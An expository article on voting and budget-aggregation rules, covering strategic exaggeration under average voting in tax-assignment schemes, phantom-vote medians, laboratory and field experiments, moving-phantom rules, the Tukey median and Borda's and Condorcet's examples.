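Like the oil companies that had to agree on one level of output, taxpayers make a joint decision when a government lets them choose where part of their tax goes. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, treat such schemes as votes decided by the average. Suppose the money can go to Catholic schools or public schools. Each taxpayer's vote is the fraction of their payment that they give to Catholic schools. The fraction of the whole fund that goes to Catholic schools is the average of these votes, weighted by the tax each person pays.

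### Which taxes fit the description

The French training tax is the closest match. Firms had to pay 0.5% of their payroll towards education, but they could divide the payment among schools, universities and training programmes as they liked. The tax raised €2 billion in 2011, and the business school ESSEC got 22% of its budget from it. In the Canadian provinces of Ontario and Saskatchewan, households choose whether the Catholic or the public school board receives their property tax. The resulting split is also a weighted average, although the only possible votes are 0 and 1.

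Spain, Italy and Portugal let people assign a small part of their income tax to a church or another organization. In Spain the share is 0.5%, according to *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003). These schemes fit the theory less well, because some of them allow only a few fixed votes, whereas the theory allows any fraction. Italy also divides its fund according to how many taxpayers choose each recipient, so a rich taxpayer's choice counts no more than a poor one's. The German church tax, which Renault and Trannoy also name, doesn't fit because it is a surcharge that only members of certain religious communities pay, so nobody is dividing money they would owe anyway.

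### What strategic taxpayers do

Suppose three people pay the same tax and want Catholic schools to get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 of the fund. If they all vote honestly, the average is 0.4. The first two want less and can lower the average by voting 0, while the third wants more and can raise it by voting 1. The votes 0, 0 and 1 give an average of 1/3. The first two would still like less, but they cannot vote below 0, and the third cannot vote above 1. These votes are a Nash equilibrium, meaning no voter can do better by changing only their own vote.

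The same reasoning works for any number of voters and any weights. If the other people's votes contribute S to the result, a person who pays a share w of the tax can bring about any result from S to S + w. If their wish lies in this range, they can get it by voting (wish − S)/w. If it is lower than S, their best vote is 0, and if it is higher than S + w, their best vote is 1. In equilibrium, everyone whose wish is above the result votes 1, and everyone whose wish is below it votes 0. Only someone whose wish equals the result may vote for something in between, and even that vote is usually an exaggeration. If the middle person in the example wanted 0.4 instead of 0.2, they would vote 0.2, because the votes 0, 0.2 and 1 average 0.4.

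In a large group, the result is the fraction y for which the people who want more than y pay a fraction y of the tax. There is only one such fraction, because raising y can only shrink the group who want more. Renault and Trannoy prove that there is always only one equilibrium result, and they credit the economist Bilodeau's 1994 study of such taxes with proving that no group of voters can gain by changing their votes together. Their model assumes that voters know each other's wishes, but in related work they found that the result in large populations approaches the same value without this knowledge.

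The equilibrium result is also a median. Suppose n people pay equal tax, k of them want more than k/n and vote 1, and the other n − k want less and vote 0. The result, k/n, is the median of a list made up of the n wishes and the fractions 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. The list has n − k wishes and k − 1 fractions below k/n, and k wishes and n − 1 − k fractions above it, which makes n − 1 numbers on each side. A similar count works when the result is somebody's exact wish. In the example, the list is 0.1, 0.2, 1/3, 2/3 and 0.9, and its median is 1/3.

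The added numbers are called phantom votes. When people pay different amounts of tax, the phantom votes are the running totals of their tax shares, starting with the person who wants the highest number and working down. If the person who wants 0.9 pays 60% of the tax and the person who wants 0.2 pays 30%, the phantom votes are 0.6 and 0.9, and the result is 0.6. The weighted median would be 0.9, because the person who wants 0.9 has more than half the weight.

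### Moulin's theorem

Phantom votes come from a theorem that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1980. It covers rules that depend only on the members' best points, treat all members alike, and never choose an option if another would suit someone better and nobody worse. With single-peaked preferences, the strategy-proof rules of this kind are exactly those that take the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed phantom votes.

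The rule depends on where the phantoms are placed. If there is an odd number of members, placing half the phantoms at 0 and half at 1 gives the ordinary median, because they cancel out. Placing them all at 0 gives the lowest report, and placing them all at 1 gives the highest.

Nobody gains by misreporting. For any one member, the phantoms and everyone else's reports make up 2n − 2 fixed numbers, of which the middle two are L and H. The member's report becomes the result if it lies between L and H. If it is below L, the result is L, and if it is above H, the result is H. An honest report therefore gives the point between L and H closest to the member's wish, and no other report can do better. In the example, for the person who wants 0.2, the other numbers are 0.1, 1/3, 2/3 and 0.9, so L is 1/3 and H is 2/3. Any report up to 1/3 gives 1/3, and a higher one gives a result further from 0.2.

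A government whose taxpayers all had equal weight could therefore get the strategic result without the exaggeration by asking people what they want, adding evenly spaced phantoms and taking the median. Müller and Puppe's conclusion that only one person votes does not apply to this rule. It requires the result to move whenever everyone's wish moves in the same direction, but if all three wishes in the example rise by 0.05, the result is still 1/3.

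### Which changes in wishes still count

The honest average moves whenever a single wish changes. The strategic average mostly reflects how many people are on each side of the result.

| Wishes | Median | Average of honest votes | Average of strategic votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
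| 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

If the third person's wish drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the strategic result stays the same, because that person still wants more than 1/3 and still votes 1. The result also stays the same if the middle person's wish rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Once that wish passes 1/3, the result equals it, up to a maximum of 2/3.

One person can move the strategic result by at most 1/n when taxes are equal, because the phantoms are 1/n apart and L and H are never further apart than that. The median has no such limit, and in the last row it moves by 0.6 when the middle person changes their mind.

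Changes in tax shares work in a similar way. If some of the tax burden shifts between two people who both want less than the result, the result stays the same, because both vote 0. If it shifts between someone who wants less than the result and someone who wants more, the result changes, unless it is exactly what some person wants and that person can offset the shift by changing their own vote.

### How far exaggeration can move the result

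Renault and Trannoy also worked out how far strategic votes can pull the result from the average wish in a large group. If the result is y, people with a share y of the weight want y or more, so the average wish is at least y × y. If the average wish is 0.5, the result therefore cannot be higher than the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. By symmetry, it cannot be lower than 0.29. The weighted median could be anywhere from 0 to 1. For example, if people with just over half the weight want 0 and the rest want 1, the median is 0.

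The average's main advantage in a divided society is that it gives the minority a share of the money. If 60% of taxpayers want only public schools, 40% want only Catholic schools, and all pay the same tax, Catholic schools get nothing under the median and 40% under the average. Nobody needs to exaggerate to get this result. In their earlier paper, Renault and Trannoy show that, with equal weights, strategic average voting never produces a more extreme result than majority voting. With weights based on tax, though, a poor minority can do worse under the average than under the median.

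The average also loses much of its advantage when most people want a result close to one end of the scale. Suppose 20% of taxpayers want 0.2 of the money to go to Catholic schools and everyone else wants nothing to go there. The average wish is 0.04, but if the 20% all vote 1, the result is 0.2, five times the average wish. The others cannot offset this because they already vote 0, the lowest possible vote. The range of possible results is narrower for the average with strategic voting than for the median whenever the average wish lies between 1/4 and 3/4, but outside this interval neither range contains the other.

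Even when the average wish is in the middle, the median can be closer to it in a particular case, because these are only limits on what can happen.

### The case for the average

Renault and Trannoy justify the average wish with a set of axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule might have to meet. Unanimity requires that if everyone has the same wish, that wish is the result. "Cancellation of opposite changes" requires that if one person's wish goes up and another's goes down by the same amount, the result stays the same. When all members have equal weight, the average is the only rule that meets both conditions.

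The example shows how the proof works. The wishes start at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Raising the first by 0.3 and lowering the third by 0.3 gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. Raising the second by 0.2 and lowering the third by 0.2 then makes all three 0.4, so by unanimity the result is 0.4. Neither step can change the result, so it must also be 0.4 for the original wishes.

For unequal weights they add two conditions. First, the result may depend only on the total weight of the people who share each wish, so one person with two fifths of the weight counts the same as two people with the same wish and a fifth each. Second, a tiny change in weights must not make the result jump. The weighted median violates this condition because it jumps when the halfway mark moves from one wish to another.

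People who prefer the median can appeal to a different kind of cancellation, which Renault and Trannoy take from the economist Ching. Under this principle, two new voters, one who wants 0 and one who wants 1, should cancel each other out. In the example, adding them leaves the median at 0.2 but raises the average from 0.4 to 0.44. No unanimous rule can satisfy both kinds of cancellation, so a group has to decide whether the distance between opinions matters or only which side people are on.

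However, the axioms apply to people's true wishes, so they don't justify the result when people vote strategically. That result ignores many of the differences in distance that made the average attractive. Renault and Trannoy point out that no voting procedure can guarantee that its Nash equilibrium result is the average of the true wishes.

### Limits on what people may report

One remedy is to limit how high or low people can vote. Renault and Trannoy interpret the small percentages in Spain and Italy as a cap on votes. If nobody in the example could vote above 0.6, the votes would be 0, 0 and 0.6, and the result would be 0.2. If nobody could vote below 0.1, the votes would be 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and the result would be the honest average, 0.4. But limits can rule out a division that everyone wants. With a cap of 0.6, Catholic schools could never get more than 0.6 of the fund, even if every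 taxpayer wanted 0.9.

*Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar 2015) compares the total welfare that the median and the average give committee members when the allowed reports are chosen to maximize it. Members have private information, and what is best for one may depend on what the others know. If the information is uniformly distributed, the average beats the median for any number of members, however much their interests depend on each other's information. In large groups, the same holds for a broad class of other distributions. This is a strong argument for the average, but it relies on a designer who knows enough about the group to set good limits. Limits that suit one set of wishes can do badly with another, as the cap of 0.6 shows.

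Another popular remedy is to drop the highest and lowest reports, as the Olympic average does. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) show in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* that people can still benefit from exaggerating under this rule.

In one of their examples, five people want 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. If they report honestly, the Olympic average is 0.35. The person who wants 0.65 finds this too low and reports 1. The rule discards the 1 but now counts the 0.85, so the result rises to 0.42. When the person who wants 0.85 also reports 1 and the other three report 0, the rule discards one 1 and one 0. The remaining reports are 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3.

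Under trimming, if all five people report the same number, no single person can change the result, because the rule drops any report that differs. Every such agreement is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Louis and colleagues instead look for equilibria in which no group can gain by changing its reports together, and they find that the result is then unique. It is again a median with phantoms. For five people, the phantoms are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 under the ordinary average, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 under the Olympic average, and 0, 0, 1 and 1 under the median. Trimming pushes the phantoms outwards, so it moves the result towards the median wish and away from the centre of the scale. In these equilibria, under every rule except the median, at most one person reports a number other than 0 or 1.

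### What people did in the laboratory

Louis and colleagues tested this with 135 students at the University of Cyprus, 45 for each of the three rules. In each of up to 80 rounds, new groups of five picked a number from 1 to 100. Each student had a personal target and earned 100 points minus the distance between the target and the group's number. Students could see each other's targets and watch the votes change until time ran out.

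| Average distance (points on the scale) | Average rule | Olympic average | Median rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result from the predicted equilibrium | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| Result from what honest votes would give | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |
| Result from the median target | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
| Result from the centre of the scale | 15.63 | 20.28 | 31.05 |
| Student's vote from their own target | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |

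Students exaggerated almost as much under the Olympic average as under the ordinary one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Trimming didn't bring the results noticeably closer to the average target either. Under both rules, the equilibrium predicted the results better than honest voting did. Louis and colleagues estimate that the results were a mixture of about 77% equilibrium and 23% honest voting.

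The experiment made strategic voting easy because students had full information, many rounds of practice and a live view of everyone's votes. The researchers also chose sets of targets for which the three rules should give different results, so the differences in the table are larger than they would be with random targets.

The earliest experiment on the average rule found less exaggeration. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) asked participants to vote on the quantity of a public good, which was set at the average of the votes. The experimenters assigned participants their preferences, so they could compare each vote with the voter's true preference. According to Renault and Trannoy, participants did not strongly misrepresent their preferences, and the result fell between the predictions for honest and strategic voting.

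People also seem to respect a compromise less if they had to exaggerate and vote for something far from it. *Beyond Outcomes* (2018), by Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, compared the average with a rule that has the same equilibrium result but encourages people to vote for a range of options that includes that result. After each decision, participants could propose a revision, and the computer put one randomly chosen proposal into effect. The group's decision had a weight of about 30% in people's proposals under the other rule, but only about 10% under the average.

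### A bike workshop and a campus garden

*Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2022) provides evidence on whether people exaggerate as much when real projects are at stake and they do not know what others want. In a field experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in July 2017, Puppe and Rollmann emailed 510 students, divided into 30 groups of 17, and asked each group to split €100 between a self-help bike workshop and a campus garden. Half the groups used the average and half the median, taking the midpoint of the two middle votes when the number of votes was even. Voting took about five minutes and was unpaid.

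Puppe and Rollmann expected higher turnout under the average than under the median, because every vote affects the average but may not affect the median.

Turnout was 29.0% under the average (74 students) and 25.9% under the median (66 students). The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real one. In a regression, turnout was an estimated 3.7 percentage points higher under the average, with a standard error of about 4, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower turnout to turnout about 11 points higher. Every group had at least two voters, so unlike in Müller and Puppe's imaginary faculty meeting, the prospect of having no effect did not keep everyone but one person at home. Their theorem does not strictly apply here, however, because of the midpoint convention.

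Students judged their own influence poorly. Taking part changed the result by an average of €4.48 under the average rule and €7.90 under the median rule, yet students in the average groups did not think they had less influence than those in the median groups. About 81% of students in the average groups overestimated their influence, compared with 64% in the median groups. They also expected about nine voters per group, nearly twice the actual number, which should have made them think their influence was smaller.

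The votes showed little sign of exaggeration. In equilibrium, nearly everyone in the average groups would have asked for €0 or €100 for the bike workshop. But the votes were distributed similarly under both rules, and only about a fifth of all voters chose €0, €1, €99 or €100. When asked afterwards, 5 of the 74 voters in the average groups and 6 of the 66 in the median groups said they had not voted for what they wanted. One student in an average group wanted €85 for the workshop, expected the result to be €51, and asked for €100.

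The workshop received €64.97 per group on average under the average rule and €70.47 under the median, a difference that was not significant. The results varied more among the groups that used the median. In one of them, three students voted for €85, €100 and €100, so the garden got nothing. Under the average rule, the garden would have got €5.

In the same university's laboratory, however, participants did vote as the equilibrium predicts under the average rule when the best strategy was easy to see (Puppe and Rollmann 2021, *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*). In the field, students voted only once, knew nothing about the others' votes, and were giving money to two projects that many of them may have liked. Any of these differences could explain why they were more honest.

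Tax data are harder to interpret. Renault and Trannoy report that French firms, especially small ones, typically gave their whole training tax to a single institution, as the equilibrium predicts. But a firm that cared about only one school, or wanted to avoid extra paperwork, would have done the same.

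## Dividing a budget among three or more projects

When a city divides a budget between two projects, choosing one project's share also determines the other's. With three projects, such as parks, roads and clinics, the city has to choose two shares, and taking the median proposal for each project can give amounts that don't add up to the total budget.

Suppose three voters divide 100 among three projects, and each wants to split the money equally between two of them.

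| | Project A | Project B | Project C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Voter 2 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Median | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Average | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |

The averages always add up to the budget, because their sum equals the average of the voters' totals, and every voter's total is 100. The medians can add up to more than the budget, as here, or less. If each voter wanted all the money to go to a different project, every median would be 0. With two projects and an odd number of voters, the medians always add up to the budget, because the voter with the median wish for one project also has the median wish for the other.

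### Rescaling the medians

The simplest way to make the medians add up to the budget is to multiply them all by the same factor. In the example the factor is 2/3, and each project gets 33.3. But Puppe and Rollmann show that this rescaled median gives some voters a reason to lie. They measure how far a budget is from a voter's wish by adding up the differences on all projects.

| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
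|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Voter 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Voter 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Voter 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Rescaled median | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

The medians add up to 80, so the rule multiplies them by 1.25, and the result is 30 away from voter 1's wish. If voter 1 instead reports 35, 35 and 30, the medians for A and B are still 10, but the median for C drops to 30. The total is now 50, so the rule doubles the medians to 20, 20 and 60, which is exactly what voter 1 wanted.

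On a single line, a voter cannot change the other numbers in the median, but here voter 1's report on C also changes the factor that multiplies A and B. Honest voting remains optimal only in special cases. Puppe and Rollmann prove that if one voter has the median wish for every project, honest voting by everyone is an equilibrium. In that case, the medians add up to the budget without rescaling.

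### The experiment

Puppe and Rollmann compared the average and the rescaled median in a laboratory experiment in October 2015. They put 120 participants in 24 fixed groups of five, and twelve groups used each rule. Each participant was assigned a preferred division of 100 units among three projects and earned 10 + 760/(4 + d) points per round, where d is the distance between the group's result and that division. An exact match earned 200 points, worth €2, but a result at a distance of 10 earned 64. Each group played three of four sets of preferred divisions. For each set, participants knew only their own preferred division in five rounds and knew everyone's in three.

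In theory, almost everybody should give all their money to one project under the average rule. With the five wishes in the table, voters 1, 3 and 5 vote 100 for C, voter 2 votes 100 for B, and voter 4 votes 100 for A. The result is 20 for A, 20 for B and 60 for C. The rescaled median gives the same result if voter 1 lies and the others are honest. The two rules had the same predicted result in all four sets. Under the rescaled median, voter 1 could gain by lying in two of the sets, and everyone was predicted to vote honestly in the other two.

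| | Average rule | Rescaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Votes that matched the predicted equilibrium | 35.8% | 17.0% |
| Results that left no way to help one member without hurting another | 69.8% | 76.7% |
| Average earnings per round (points) | 33.3 | 39.3 |

Participants soon learned to exaggerate under the average rule. In rounds where they knew only their own wish, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. They did much worse when the best vote was hard to work out. In one set of wishes, a participant wanted 30 for A, 15 for B and 55 for C. Their best vote was 100 for A, even though they wanted C to get the most, because the others' votes were already pushing C up to 60. Only 11% of the votes in that set matched the equilibrium.

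Under the rescaled median, no participant in voter 1's position found the profitable lie, but four out of five votes were still dishonest. Most of these participants could not change the result in their favour, so an honest report was only one of many that served them equally well, and some later said they had tried to irritate the others. About 60% of votes were a best reply to honest votes by the rest of the group. When everyone's wishes were known, participants whose own report decided the result, or who could gain by lying, were honest 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the others.

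Puppe and Rollmann take the higher earnings as an argument for the rescaled median, but the pay formula favored that rule. Points drop so steeply near a participant's wish that the best total always came from giving one participant exactly what they wanted, and the rescaled median of the true wishes did this in two of the four sets. When Puppe and Rollmann compared total distances instead of points, the rescaled median still did better, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Results could also differ with other sets of wishes.

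### Conditions that single out the average

Averages need no adjustment, and some theorems show that, under certain conditions, averaging is the only possible rule. The economist Michael Intriligator published such a theorem in 1973 for members who each report a probability for every option, which is formally the same as dividing a budget. His central condition is that the result must respond strictly to every member and equally to all of them. Elkind, Greger and colleagues report in *Settling the Score* (2024) that the theorem was wrong as he stated it and that Rice proposed a correction in 1977.

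Strict sensitivity excludes the median, because most small changes in the reports don't affect it. Equal sensitivity extends Renault and Trannoy's condition that opposite changes cancel out to every project. The result can then depend only on the average reports, but it need not equal them. For example, a rule could square each project's average report and rescale the squares to fit the budget. It would treat all voters equally, but if everyone asked for 50, 30 and 20, the first project would get 66 rather than 50. If the group also requires the result to match any unanimous request, the average is the only rule left, as with two projects.

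Elkind and colleagues derive the average without assuming equal sensitivity. They require that a project's share depend only on what voters report for that project, that the rule treat voters alike, and that if all voters report the same share for a project, it receives that share. With three or more projects, the average is the only rule that meets these conditions.

To see why, suppose one voter moves 10 units from A to B and leaves C alone. C's share cannot change, so B must gain exactly what A loses. But each project's share depends only on the reports for that project, so the gain and loss can match in every case only if moving 10 units has the same effect whatever the other voters report. This rules out the median, because its response depends on the other reports. With two projects there is no C to hold constant, and the ordinary median meets all the conditions when the number of voters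 is odd.

The rescaled median fails the last condition with four projects. Suppose three voters all want 40 for A, and each wants to split the remaining 60 equally between a different pair of the other three projects. The medians are 40, 30, 30 and 30, which add up to 130, so after rescaling A gets less than 31.

The average meets eight of the ten conditions that Elkind and colleagues examine, and the rescaled median meets only one. The average fails strategy-proofness (someone can gain by misreporting their wishes) and efficiency (another budget can suit someone better and nobody worse). Elkind and colleagues argue that strategy-proofness matters less in settings like a large conference, where attendees can hardly predict each other's wishes. The Karlsruhe participants learned to exaggerate without knowing anyone else's wish, but they saw the group's result after every round, which gave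 them an advantage over people who vote once.

### Phantom votes that move

Groups that worry about lying can still use medians. When the options lie on a single line, the strategy-proof rules take the median of the reports and some fixed phantom votes. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to several projects by moving the phantoms until the projects' medians add up to the budget.

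With n voters there are n + 1 phantoms, which all start at 0. For each project, the rule takes the median of the n reports and the n + 1 phantoms. Because the phantoms outnumber the voters, every median starts at 0. The phantoms then rise towards 100 on a schedule the group fixed in advance, and the medians rise or stay where they are. If all the phantoms reached 100, every median would be 100, and their total would be more than 100. Since the medians move without jumping, they add up to exactly 100 at some point, and the rule stops there.

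Different schedules give different rules. In the one that Freeman and colleagues call independent markets, the phantoms are always evenly spaced from 0 upward, and the gap between them grows. In their example, three voters want to divide a budget of 100 as (0, 50, 50), (50, 50, 0) and (90, 0, 10). The ordinary medians for the three projects are 50, 50 and 10, which add up to 110, or 10 more than the budget.

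| Position of the four phantoms | Median for A | Median for B | Median for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 0, 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 0, 30, 60, 90 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 130 |

The result is 40, 40 and 20.

Freeman and colleagues prove that a voter cannot gain by lying to shift the phantoms if voters judge a budget by its total distance from their wish. Suppose first that the phantoms stay put while a voter lies. Each median can then only move away from that voter's wish, for the same reason as on a single line. Say these moves add up to 12. The medians added up to the budget before the lie, so their sum is now at most 12 above or below it. The phantoms then move to correct this difference, which changes the medians by at most 12 in total. Even if all of that change helps the voter, it can only make up for the 12 already lost.

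Rescaling has no such limit because the medians were already out of balance. In the earlier example, voter 1's lie lowered the median for C by 30, and rescaling then distributed 50, all of it where voter 1 wanted it.

The guarantee depends on how voters weigh the projects. In the last example, the first voter wants 50 for C and gets 20. By reporting 0, 0 and 100, that voter changes the result to 50, 25 and 25. The total distance from the voter's wish rises from 80 to 100, but C gets 5 more, so a voter who cared mostly about C would gain by lying.

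With two projects, the moving-phantom rules are the only strategy-proof rules that treat voters alike, treat projects alike and give results that change continuously with the votes. Freeman and colleagues did not know whether this holds for three or more projects. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024), de Berg, Freeman and colleagues found that other such rules exist, but that they cannot guarantee results closer to fair shares than the moving-phantom rules do in the worst case.

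### Giving each group of voters its share

Freeman and colleagues wanted a rule to be proportional as well as to encourage honest voting. A single-minded voter wants all the money to go to one project. They call a rule proportional if, when every voter is single-minded, each project's share of the budget equals its share of the voters. If six voters out of ten want everything for A, three for B and one for C, the projects must get 60, 30 and 10 percent of the budget. The average meets this condition.

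The median minimizes the total distance to the reports, so its natural counterpart for several projects is the budget with the smallest total distance to the budgets voters propose. This rule belongs to the moving-phantom family, with phantoms that rise from 0 to 100 one at a time. It does not divide the money in proportion to support. If 100 voters want everything for A and 99 want everything for B, all the money goes to A.

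The independent markets rule is proportional. With ten voters, the phantoms reach 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Project A has six reports of 100 and four of 0, and the median of these reports and the phantoms is 60. Likewise, the medians for B and C are 30 and 10. The three medians add up to 100, so the phantoms stop there.

With two projects, the independent markets rule gives the same division as average voting does in equilibrium. With more, average voting can have several equilibria, but Freeman and colleagues describe a related game whose only equilibrium result is the independent markets division. Each voter gets one credit per project and decides how much of it to spend there, and the budget is divided in proportion to the credits spent on each project.

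The rule can also give odd results when voters agree on a project's share. Elkind and colleagues consider two voters, one who wants to split the budget 80, 20, 0 and another who wants 80, 0, 20. Independent markets gives the first project only 60, although both voters asked for 80.

### What proportional shares cost

*Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) examines how much total voter satisfaction is lost when a rule has to be proportional. It measures a voter's satisfaction by overlap, the part of the budget that goes where the voter wanted it. For each project, the overlap is the smaller of the amount the voter wanted and the amount the project receives.

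Suppose 10 voters out of 100 want the whole budget to go to the same project, and the other 90 each want it to go to a project of their own. If the shared project gets all the money, those 10 voters each have an overlap of 1 and the rest have 0, for a total satisfaction of 10. A proportional rule gives the shared project 10% and every other project 1%, so the total is 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, less than a fifth as much.

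Cembrano and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for 100 voters. With n voters, the highest possible total satisfaction is at most n/(2√n − 1) times the total under the best proportional rules, and no proportional rule can guarantee a smaller factor when √n is a whole number. A second limit is (√m + 1)/2, where m is the number of projects. For three projects it is about 1.37, so a group can have proportional shares and still keep at least 73% of the highest possible satisfaction, however many voters there are.

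One rule that meets both limits, *UtilProp*, is also strategy-proof. Its phantoms rise one after another, each stopping at its place in an even spacing between 0 and 100. Cembrano and colleagues show that no other proportional moving-phantom rule gives a higher total overlap on any profile. For the three voters in the phantom example, UtilProp gives 45, 45 and 10, with a total overlap of 2.0, compared with 1.9 for independent markets. The worst-case loss under independent markets is much larger and grows in proportion to the number of voters.

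These ratios depend on measuring overlap. If all voters but one want everything for A and the last wants a tiny amount for B, any proportional, strategy-proof rule grants the tiny amount. This hardly changes anyone's overlap, but it multiplies the total distance from the voters' wishes, which is almost zero without the grant. Some loss is unavoidable. Cembrano and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can be strategy-proof, proportional and efficient at once.

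Proportionality in this sense also guarantees nothing to voters who want to split the money, so Cembrano and colleagues study a stronger version. Each voter controls an equal part of the budget, and none of it may go to a project that ends up with more than that voter wanted. The worst-case loss as a function of the number of voters is no greater than before, but no rule that treats projects alike is then strategy-proof. If one voter wants 50, 50 and 0 and the other wants equal thirds, the result has to be equal thirds. If the first voter instead claims to want 41.7, 29.2 and 29.2, that becomes the result, and its overlap with what they really want rises from 66.7 to 70.8.

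### Changing what people vote on

Another way to keep majority voting is to change the questions on the ballot. Until 1974 the US Congress voted on spending requests one at a time, and the total was the sum of the approved amounts. A reform that year required it to vote on the total first and divide it afterwards. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, examine when this helps.

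Suppose one legislator wants to spend 10 on education and 10 on defence, a second wants 10 and 40, and a third wants 40 and 10. If they vote on each item separately, the medians are 10 and 10. If they vote instead on the total and on the difference between the two items, their preferred totals are 20, 50 and 50, and their preferred differences are 0, −30 and 30. The medians are then 50 and 0, so each item gets 25. The averages are 20 and 20 either way.

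Gershkov and colleagues assume that voters dislike a result in proportion to its squared straight-line distance from their wish, which makes the average best for the group. In this setting, voting on the total and the difference comes closer to the average than separate votes do. In a large group, separate votes produce at most twice the minimum total squared distance. Voting on the total and the difference keeps it within about 14% of the minimum if the wishes for the two items are independent and follow the same log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution.

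But voting on the total can also do harm. Suppose there are two items, and on each, independently, 40% of voters want 0, 30% want 0.45 and 30% want 1. The median for each item is 0.45, close to the average of 0.435. The median total is 1, which is further from the average total of 0.87.

With an odd number of voters and two dimensions, majority votes on any two perpendicular questions are strategy-proof and efficient under these preferences. A budget with three projects has two dimensions, since the third project gets the rest. The three voters at the start of this section could therefore vote on A's share and then on how much more B should get than C. The medians are 50 and 0, so the result is 50, 25 and 25. If they voted instead on B's share and on how much more A should get than C, B would get the 50, so whoever writes the ballot decides which project gets half the money.

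### The Tukey median

The Tukey median avoids this dependence on the questions because its definition uses every direction. With three projects, each possible budget is a point in a triangle. A point's depth is the smallest number of voters' wishes on either side of any straight line through it, including wishes on the line. The Tukey medians are the points with the greatest depth. If all the wishes lie on one line, this gives the ordinary median.

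In small groups the rule often leaves many points tied. For the three voters who each want to split the money between two projects, every budget in the triangle formed by their wishes has depth 1, including the average. In the rescaling example with five voters, the greatest depth is 2, and both voter 1's wish and the rescaled median reach it.

In *Multi-Dimensional Social Choice under Frugal Information*, Nehring and Puppe justify the Tukey median for a group that knows each voter's favourite budget but not how the voter ranks the others. With three or more projects there is usually no Condorcet winner, even if the group knows the full rankings. They therefore compare two budgets by the fewest votes each could expect against the other, given what the group knows.

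At first they assume only that preferences are convex, which roughly means that a compromise between two budgets is never worse than both of them. This assumption is too weak, because a voter could prefer either of two budgets unless the voter's ideal budget lies on a line with them. A budget is therefore sure to get votes only from people who want exactly that budget. If two voters want the same budget and the others all want slightly different budgets from one another, the pair's budget wins, even if the others are clustered far away from it.

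Nehring and Puppe then assume that each voter's satisfaction falls off in ellipses around their wish, and that the group has no reason to expect different shapes for different voters. Under these assumptions every winner is a Tukey median, and when several points tie for the greatest depth, some of them win. The pair's wish now loses to a budget slightly closer to the cluster, because it could win only if the other voters' ellipses had unusual shapes that differed from one another.

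## Condorcet's 81 ballots

Voters dividing a budget give numbers, but those choosing among candidates usually give only a ranking. Averaging rankings requires a rule for turning places into points. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda presented one to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770.

In *On elections by ballot*, Borda gives an example with 21 voters who each name one candidate. A wins with 8 votes, against 7 for B and 6 for C. But the 13 who voted for B or C all rank A last, so A would lose to either rival by 13 votes to 8. Borda proposed that voters rank all the candidates instead, with 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. In his example, C then wins with 47 points, ahead of B with 42 and A with 37.

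Points of 2, 1 and 0 give the same order. A candidate then earns one point for every rival a voter ranks lower, so the total is the number of votes the candidate would get if the group voted on every pair. Slovenia, for example, still uses the method to elect two members of parliament, one for its Italian minority and one for its Hungarian minority.

### The objection

The Marquis de Condorcet replied in 1785. Barnett translates the passage in *The French Connection*. It refers to Borda only as "a celebrated Geometer". Condorcet granted that the method was simple and avoided many errors of ordinary voting, but thought it "not strictly protected" from going against the majority. He gave an example with 81 voters.

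| Voters | Ranking | Points for A minus points for B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C | +1 |
| 1 | A, C, B | +2 |
| 10 | C, A, B | +1 |
| 29 | B, A, C | −1 |
| 10 | B, C, A | −2 |
| 1 | C, B, A | −1 |

A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count adds up each candidate's votes against both rivals. A gets 41 + 60 = 101 points. B gets 40 + 69 = 109 and wins, because B beats C by a wider margin than A does. C gets 21 + 12 = 33.

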